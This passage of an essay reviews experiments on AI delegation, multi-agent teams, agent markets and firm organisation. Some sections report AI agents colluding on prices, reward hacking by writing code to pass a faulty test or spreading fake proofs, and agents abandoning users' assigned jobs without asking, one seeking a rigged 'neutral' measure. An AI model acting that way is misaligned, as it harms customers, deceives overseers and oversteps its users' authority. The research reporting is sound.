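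| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a dial running from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when you see a two". But only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. Some of the drop in honesty with the dial may therefore come from its design, although the main findings held when the researchers looked at the amounts claimed instead.

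When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to machines and to humans. So the danger may depend less on using AI than on how much people leave unsaid in their instructions. A manager who tells an agent only to raise profits is in much the same position as someone turning the dial.

### Contributions decided in advance

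In another experiment, delegation seemed to make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, members could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund. If the fund reached 120 units, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose it.

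Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 groups whose members each picked one of five ready-made programs and seven of the eight whose members set up their own. The numbers are so small that two more successes among the 12 would have raised their rate from 67 to 83 per cent, close to the 87 per cent for groups that used programs.

The two experiments are compatible because they put people in different situations.

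| | Reporting die rolls | Paying into the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being selfish | Up to 25 cents, for certain | Up to 40 units saved, but with a risk of losing everything |
| Who else it affects | Only whoever pays the bonus | Five other players |
| What people tell the program | A rule, some examples or a vague goal | How much to pay in |
| What delegation changes | People can cheat without spelling it out | People cannot change their minds during the game |

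If the other five members pay a total of 100 units, a member who pays the missing 20 is certain to keep her other 20, while one who pays nothing has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Paying is therefore in a member's own interest if she trusts the others to pay their share, as in the stag hunt. A program chosen in advance can keep her from giving up in anger when someone else pays too little. People have no such self-interested reason to be honest about the die roll, so anything that makes cheating feel less like lying removes much of what kept them honest.

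Deciding in advance may affect people's behaviour more than using a machine does. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by Celso de Melo in which people acted more fairly through programs, but also did so when they had to state in advance what they would do in every situation. They also cite negotiation experiments in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they bargain directly. Such agents could make the bargains over diesel fumes that Krier proposes even more likely to fail.

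A larger follow-up found a drawback to fixing a strategy in advance. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if they missed it. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that used programs reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 whose members made their own choices. The gap was largest when members could choose among five payments instead of three. With five, about half of the groups that used programs succeeded, compared with 91 per cent of the others.

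People who delegated were no less generous than those who did not, and they paid something in more rounds, but they could not step in near the end to make up a small shortfall. A group whose payments meet the target on average will still fall short about half the time if nobody can correct them. A modern AI agent could monitor the fund and adjust its payments, but if it could also go back on its promise to contribute, the other members would have less reason to rely on that promise.

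### Groups that mix people and machines

Bots that act partly at random can help people coordinate. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported an experiment with 4,000 people in networks of 20, in which everyone had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Each person could see only their neighbours' choices, so a group could get stuck with nobody seeing a reason to change. Adding three bots that held central positions and occasionally chose at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent. Everyone in this game wanted the same outcome, so a bot's random choices could move the group out of a bad pattern without making anyone feel cheated.

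People's willingness to cooperate can depend on whether they think their partner is a human or a bot. In a 2019 study, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and told some of them the truth about which it was and lied to others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Playing many rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove the prejudice.

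People have reacted the same way to language models. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues reported in 2025 that 3,552 people became less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. They did not react this way when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI agents to disclose what they are and still win people's cooperation. Hiding the agents is a poor solution, because people would start to suspect every partner once they learned of the practice.

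Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tested groups of three people and three programs, using programs from groups that had already succeeded. Eleven of the 16 groups reached the target, about the same rate as for groups made up only of people. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought that humans had paid in more than the programs, but the programs had paid in slightly more. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it suggests that people may blame a machine for a failure it did not cause.

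### One person with AI, or a team?

Companies form teams partly because no one person knows enough. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could replace a teammate, in an experiment with staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version covers 791 people who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs made up of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

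The quality figures below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. The gain of 0.37 for one person with AI means a score about 9.6 per cent higher.

| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person alone | Chance of a solution in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

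Individuals with AI did at least about as well as pairs without it. The sample is too small to show that they did better, or that AI raised the average score of pairs.

Pairs with AI produced the most solutions in the top tenth, but each solution took two people. Two people working separately with AI would produce two solutions. If their chances are independent, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one is in the top tenth, the same as for a pair with AI. So these figures give a company little reason to put the two in one team, provided it can tell which solution is better.

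Each person or pair in the experiment came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while pairs with AI and people working alone with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. The ideas picked by those with AI were still better, because AI had improved all five. A company might therefore need fewer people to think of ideas but still want colleagues who will argue about them.

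AI also gave employees some of the other department's knowledge. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Among employees who rarely developed products, working in a pair raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while working alone with AI raised it by 0.32. AI seems to have answered some of the questions that workers in Garicano's hierarchies would take to a specialist.

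*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) reports an experiment with 435 people in 122 teams of three to five. One person with AI did as well as a team without it, but worse than a team with it. Teams did no better when every member had access to ChatGPT than when they shared a single point of access. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 2,310 people made advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner produced 60 per cent more per person, with better text but worse images. When the advertisements ran, those from both groups did about equally well.

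Organisations exist partly to manage conflict, and none of this tests that role. The pairs at Procter & Gamble were mostly strangers who worked together for one day and wanted the same thing. Neither partner had a budget to protect, so neither had a reason to exaggerate as the car managers do in Alonso and colleagues' model. Nobody had to make the product or take responsibility if it failed. The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace some of a colleague's knowledge, but it did not vary who had decision rights.

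### Statements that a group can accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for people who disagree, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election that chooses which drafts to show the group. The members vote on them and criticise the winner in private, and the system then writes new versions.

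In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but members still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points. Scores rose by about eight points after people used the machine, but did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won, so writing privately and receiving a joint statement may explain much of the convergence, whoever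 writes the statement.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues replicated the main results with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

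Critics object to both the study's goal and its measurements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion to be steered towards consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* points out that the study did not measure whether participants' attitudes to one another changed. This omission is serious because people who must go on living together need more than agreement on a text. A later essay on the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, also warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which could make the simulated election unfair to them.

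People may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants did not see the AI's work, so they might change their minds after trying it. But if sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

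Agreement was also easy to reach in these experiments because the group's statement had no practical consequences. A group can agree that taxes are too high without deciding whose services to cut. If the statement set a real budget, members could gain by exaggerating their opinions.

The Habermas Machine also requires people to read and write a lot, and human attention limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore considers handing this work to AI representatives. That would bring back the problems of delegation. Citizens would have to check whether their representatives had described their views correctly, and vague instructions might let citizens ask for things they would be ashamed to request in person.

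### From short games to lasting institutions

The great strength of these experiments is random assignment. Procter & Gamble employees were given AI at random, so the better scores of those who had it cannot be explained by keener employees choosing to use it. Comparisons between companies that did and did not adopt AI can rarely rule out this kind of self-selection.

Most of the experiments measured only people's first reactions. When Terrucha and colleagues gave their groups an unannounced second game, people who had delegated and failed contributed much more than before, while groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to do even worse. If one repetition can change behaviour this much, a single game is a poor basis for predicting how a fishing village, for example, will behave after ten years of automated monitoring.

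The volunteers also had more freedom than many employees would. In the die-roll and tax studies that used written instructions, 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves next time. An employee whose company has installed an agent may not have that choice. But her company could dismiss her for cheating, which is a much stronger reason to be honest than any in an online experiment with a few cents at stake.

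A more basic limit is that the researchers wrote and enforced the rules. The players could not change them, expel a member or set up a rival group, as people in real institutions do. A company that finds one person with AI performs as well as a pair might abolish the pairs, then discover five years later that its junior staff have never learned to judge an idea. To test for such effects, researchers would have to give AI to some branches and not others, let each branch reorganise itself, and keep measuring for years.

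## Experiments with AI agents in markets, teams and shared resources

Researchers can give teams of AI agents the same job hundreds of times, change only who reports to whom, and compare the results within days. They cannot keep reorganising a company's branches in this way. These experiments test whether agents have the abilities assumed in many theoretical models of AI-run firms and markets. The results can go out of date within months, though, so it matters which AI model the researchers used.

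### When extra agents help

Early teams of AI agents often failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems in which several language models share a job. They ran the systems mostly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent. They grouped 14 kinds of failure into unclear instructions, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking, all of which also occur in human organisations. A single agent might have failed at the same tasks, so the high failure rates do not show that teamwork was the problem.

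*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams, giving both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. It used nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. The teams had four structures: a coordinator directed the other agents, the agents debated as equals, the team combined these two approaches, or the agents worked separately and pooled their answers.

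| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a team, from worst structure to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent read the news, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were easy to see, and used up its budget on messages.

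On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, teams will become less useful as each agent improves. The threshold is only a rough guide, however, because teams also gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The comparison also gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, and a company that can afford more computing may still want a team to finish work sooner.

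No structure was best everywhere. Teams with a coordinator did best at financial analysis, and teams of equals did best at searching the web.

### A manager or a market

Rohit Krishnan's May 2026 essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*, published on Strange Loop Canon, compared a managing hub with a market. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. The hub was a strong model that split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task, and if the winner failed, another could try. A strong model also did every task alone.

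| | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub and three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market did best at reasoning, scoring 7.1, compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. Much of this lead came from one probability problem that only the market solved. There were only five reasoning tasks, so one problem can move the average by two points, the market's entire lead over the single model. The single model did best at coding, where a single agent has to keep track of the whole program.

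A more careful test found no clear difference between a market and central assignment. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, bid for 50 software repairs. They then replaced the bidding with a central router, a model that read the tasks and assigned each one. The router's assignments led to 27 successful repairs and the market's to 23. But an earlier run of the same market had produced 29, so chance alone could explain the gap.

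The router gave each repair to one worker, while the hub in Krishnan's essay split tasks into pieces that it then had to recombine. So the hub may have lost because it split tasks, not because one model made the decisions. That would fit Kim and colleagues' results in Minecraft.

Fradkin and Krishnan also found that the models are bad at judging themselves, which matters because bids depend on it. If an attempt costs c, failure brings a penalty F and the chance of success is p, a bidder paid only for success breaks even at

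(c + F(1 − p))/p.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and the penalty for failure is $2. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success needs about 63 cents to break even. If it overestimates its chance at 93 per cent, it will bid about 26 cents and lose money on average. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each succeeded at 80.6 per cent of a larger set of 93 repairs, but on average Gemini estimated its chances at 92.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 63.2 per cent. When Fradkin and Krishnan tested each model's bids against randomly drawn price limits, Gemini won 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent. Gemini still earned more, because GPT-5.2 turned down a lot of profitable work.

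These agents knew less about their own abilities than anyone who had kept a record of their past work, unlike Hayek's "man on the spot", who knows things the centre does not. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed the bidders such records, the market completed 28 repairs. A market may still be the better choice when agents belong to different owners, who know things about their own agents that they won't share. Agents might also learn to bid well. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute and gradually take on specialised roles.

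### Running a shop and trading for other people

Agents have also dealt with real customers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

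Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second agent with the title of chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the boss approved roughly eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had the same weaknesses, and unlike the specialists in Garicano's hierarchies, the boss had no extra knowledge. An agent with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, was more helpful. The company changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so we can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed.

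In December 2025 Anthropic tested a market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The employees' agents then posted offers, haggled and agreed terms, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. Anthropic ran four markets in parallel, two with only Claude Opus and two with a mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku.

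VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that people with Opus 4.5 as their agent did better financially than people with Haiku 4.5, but many did not notice the difference. This raises a problem for Krier's proposal to give poor people vouchers for good bargaining agents. Vouchers help only if people can tell which agents are good, and someone who doesn't know that she got a bad price has no reason to switch.

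An agent's instructions also affect how well it negotiates. In a 2025 tournament run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. Warm agents tended to get better results, as theories of human negotiation suggest, and dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share of the gains.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

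Agents that sell the same product can also cooperate against their customers. The best-known experiment predates modern language models. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude and they could not send messages, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

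Suppose two sellers buy an item for $10 and charge $15 for it. Each sells 50 a day and makes $250.

| Day | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $15 | $15 | $250 |
| First seller cuts its price | $14 | $15 | $400 |
| Punishment | $11 | $11 | $50 |
| Recovery | $13 | $13 | $150 |
| Back to normal | $15 | $15 | $250 |

The price cut brings in an extra $150 on the first day but costs $300 over the next two days, so a program that has learned this keeps its price at $15. Customers see steady high prices and no price war, because the threat of one is enough to deter price cuts. The threat of retaliation lets two villages protect a lake in the same way.

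Those programs needed a very large number of practice rounds, but language models do not. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents using GPT-4 soon settled on high prices without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went, so a company could raise its prices, perhaps without meaning to, by telling its agent to think about long-run profit.

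Newer agents also coordinate prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight Claude agents sold identical goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Anthropic does not say which Claude model it used. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list.

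Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit deal, because sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices when they compete. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing whether prices stay well above cost and what happens to a seller who cuts its price. Still, better models have not removed the problem. It would be surprising if they did, because an agent that is good at maximising profit should also be good at finding profitable ways to cooperate. A competition authority could forbid private channels between sellers' agents, but the agents could still coordinate through public prices, which customers' agents need to compare shops.

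### Shared lakes, funds and queues

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could show restraint when it helped everyone. Five agents shared a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they left in it doubled each month up to that limit. If each took 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 would grow back to 100 and they could fish indefinitely. If each took 15, the lake would hold only 50 tonnes a month later. Most models fished the lake out, and even the best avoided collapse in only about half of the simulations. These figures are out of date, but the test shows that agents able to discuss fishing limits sensibly may not keep to them.

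Better reasoning doesn't guarantee more cooperation. In a public-goods game, each player chooses how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone shares the proceeds equally. If there are four players and each dollar paid in becomes $1.60, the player who pays it gets back only 40 cents, even though the group as a whole gains. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering, often cooperated less than some ordinary language models. The reasoning models may have been better at seeing that players lose money by paying in.

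In 2026 Anthropic found a similar failure among Claude agents that shared a queue for computing jobs. The agents could not communicate with one another and sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Job applicants cause the same kind of congestion when each can send 50 letters. A limit on each agent's requests would prevent this congestion among agents without relying on voluntary restraint.

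Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 of them started work on a computer game, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their own copy of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected in the same round. This similarity helps when all the agents should do the same thing, as in the stag hunt, but hurts when they should spread out across different jobs, suppliers or hours of the day. If everyone in a city used the same agent, for example, they might all try to book the same dentist.

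### How cheating spreads through a team

Norms can help a group when nobody is enforcing the rules, but agents can pick up bad norms as easily as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could act dishonestly by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

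OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone and 33 per cent of the time in teams that had not yet produced any work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing a teammate get away with cheating had a much larger effect.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in view | After seeing one accepted cheat | After seeing three |
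|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This does not show that Claude models in general avoid copying cheats, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied them far more often than GPT-5.5.

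In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. One reason may be that they learned a method from the record as well as a norm. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example they had of code that passed. If so, removing a cheat from the shared files should work better than leaving it there with a label. For the same reason, an employer might avoid circulating the details of an expenses fraud.

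Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one example of cheating and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning, so they seem to give official approval more weight than a colleague's objection.

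Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheat was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after it took hold, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, or 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more when the same agent continued within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The figure fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. This remedy is easy to apply because replacing an agent is far easier than replacing an employee.

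All of these tasks involved programming and a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating has also started without being planted. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, Paglieri and colleagues (2026) set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technology site tbreak. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through the shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, warned other agents, stopped work and filed complaints that nobody was reading.

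### What newer models do better

Better models have overcome some of these failures. In 2026 Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. In the 80-agent groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most of the changes conflicted and were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the first model whose agents edited the same files and still got their changes merged. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so the experiment is little evidence that agents have reached the coordination threshold described in *Organizing Intelligence*, beyond which a firm has no best size.

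Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. For most models, giving one agent all the information works much better than having a group discuss it. This favours centralising information wherever it can be moved, although the gap is already much smaller for Mythos 5, the best model.

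Newer models are also harder to deceive. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by comparing the reports. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed about 85 per cent accurate, while Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. A headquarters agent like this could catch some of the exaggeration that Alonso and colleagues expect from division managers, if several managers reported on the same facts.

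The largest improvement came when agents had conflicting orders. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

In several of these runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had given them. The agents did not ask their users, who might well have agreed to a contest. In one run, an agent also looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own version. A company whose agents deal with other people's agents therefore has to decide beforehand what its own agents may concede, just as it already limits what a salesperson can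 sign.

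## Evidence from firms on size, management layers and who decides

Companies often reallocate decision rights, such as a salesperson's authority to sign contracts, when they get new technology. They have had decades to adjust to databases and company networks but only a few years to adjust to generative AI, so the evidence on the older technologies is more settled and gives a baseline for judging claims about AI.

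### Tools for knowing and tools for asking

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, argue that computing has two opposite effects on where decisions are made. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war and peace because it took too long to ask his government. Fast communication has since moved those decisions to ministers at home. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose and treat many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they have medical information to hand. In Garicano's model of hierarchies, workers pass up the problems they cannot solve. Technology that makes knowledge easier to get should therefore move decisions down, and technology that makes it easier to ask a superior should move them up.

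To test this, Bloom and colleagues studied about 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and assigned tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager (the manager's span of control). The researchers then matched the answers with a commercial survey of the software each firm used.

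| Technology | What it makes easier | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning (ERP), which joins a company's records in one system | Knowing about orders, stocks, machines and finances | Plant managers decided more, headquarters less |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Solving problems on the factory floor | Workers decided more, and more people reported to each plant manager |
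| Intranets, which are private company networks | Asking headquarters | Plant managers decided less, headquarters more |

Managers of plants with ERP scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher for autonomy than similar managers without it, and managers of plants with intranets scored about 0.19 lower. On these figures, a company with both would be about as centralised as one with neither. That may be why the number of computers per worker had no clear link with autonomy.

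These are correlations, but the opposite signs make some other explanations less likely. If computers mattered mainly because they help plants coordinate, both tools should have given plant managers more freedom. If they mattered because they help bosses watch their staff, both should have given managers less. Bloom and colleagues also tried to isolate cause by using distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP has its headquarters. Plants nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have SAP's software, and their managers had more autonomy. The effect estimated from distance was about nine times as large as in the simple comparison, but its margin of error included zero. The study is therefore good evidence about the direction of each effect but poor evidence about its size.

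AI can help people solve problems themselves or get information from others. For example, a chatbot can tell a machinist how to fix a fault, and an agent can send headquarters an hourly summary of every plant without headquarters having to ask. A finding that "AI" centralises or disperses decisions may therefore depend on which use was more common in the firms studied.

### Cookie shops, Walmart and the growth of chains

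In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the instructions came from live forecasts of customer numbers. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Managers at headquarters, each in charge of a category of goods, decided what and how much every store would stock. By 1991 Walmart had also launched Retail Link, a system that gave suppliers live sales figures. Walmart was therefore sharing information with more companies while leaving decisions about stock to fewer people.

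A satellite link is a communication tool, so Walmart fits Bloom and colleagues' theory. Mrs. Fields is harder to classify. Its technology could have given shop managers a forecast of the afternoon's customers to help them decide what to bake, but the company used it to tell them what to bake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig picked both examples because decisions moved to the centre, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often.

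Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite broader trends that fit their model's predictions. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. A 2023 paper they cite, by Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang, found that firms investing heavily in information technology grew, mostly in sales rather than staff. Success could also lead to the investment, since successful firms can afford more computers.

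Rising concentration before 2022 cannot by itself confirm a prediction about AI. Most of the rise in retail came before any shop had real AI. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about a half to a third. Other research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite attributes most of the later rise in national retail concentration to chains expanding into new areas. Anyone who wrote a theory of AI and concentration in 2025 also already knew about this trend, so it cannot be used to test the theory.

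The retail figures imply that the four largest retailers' market share rose by roughly half a percentage point a year for 50 years. At that rate, it would reach 45 per cent in ten years without any effect from AI. A faster rise would be evidence that AI had an effect, especially if concentration rose faster in industries that adopted AI early than in similar industries that did not. It still would not show who makes the decisions, because it measures only ownership and sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that past trends do not necessarily predict what more powerful AI will do.

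### Fewer managers

Studies of AI have mostly counted managers rather than examined who makes decisions. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used online résumés covering about 64 per cent of full-time American workers. It measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its staff with skills such as machine learning, and excluded technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than make it.

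Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with a 1.6 per cent rise in the share of junior employees, and with falls of 0.8 per cent in the share of middle managers and 0.7 per cent in the share of senior managers. These figures are probably percentage points of the whole workforce, because they add up to almost zero. In a company of 1,000 people, that would mean about 16 more junior employees and 15 fewer managers.

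The study compares changes within firms and controls for industry, location and other characteristics, but it still finds only a correlation. A company's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it would invest in AI, so the correlation is not simply due to flatter companies investing more. But a plan to launch new products could have led a company both to invest in AI and to hire more junior staff. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, a related paper by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, linked AI investment to growing employment, mainly through new products. A growing company that hires 100 analysts who manage nobody becomes flatter even if every manager keeps her job and makes the same decisions as before.

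Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the résumés of 7 million employees to measure management layers in over 3,100 listed American firms, and found ten on average. Firms added layers after listing on the stock market and removed some after adopting AI. Firms also had flatter hierarchies when competitors threatened their products. This threat may lead a firm both to adopt AI and to cut managers, so the finding that cuts followed adoption does not show that AI caused them.

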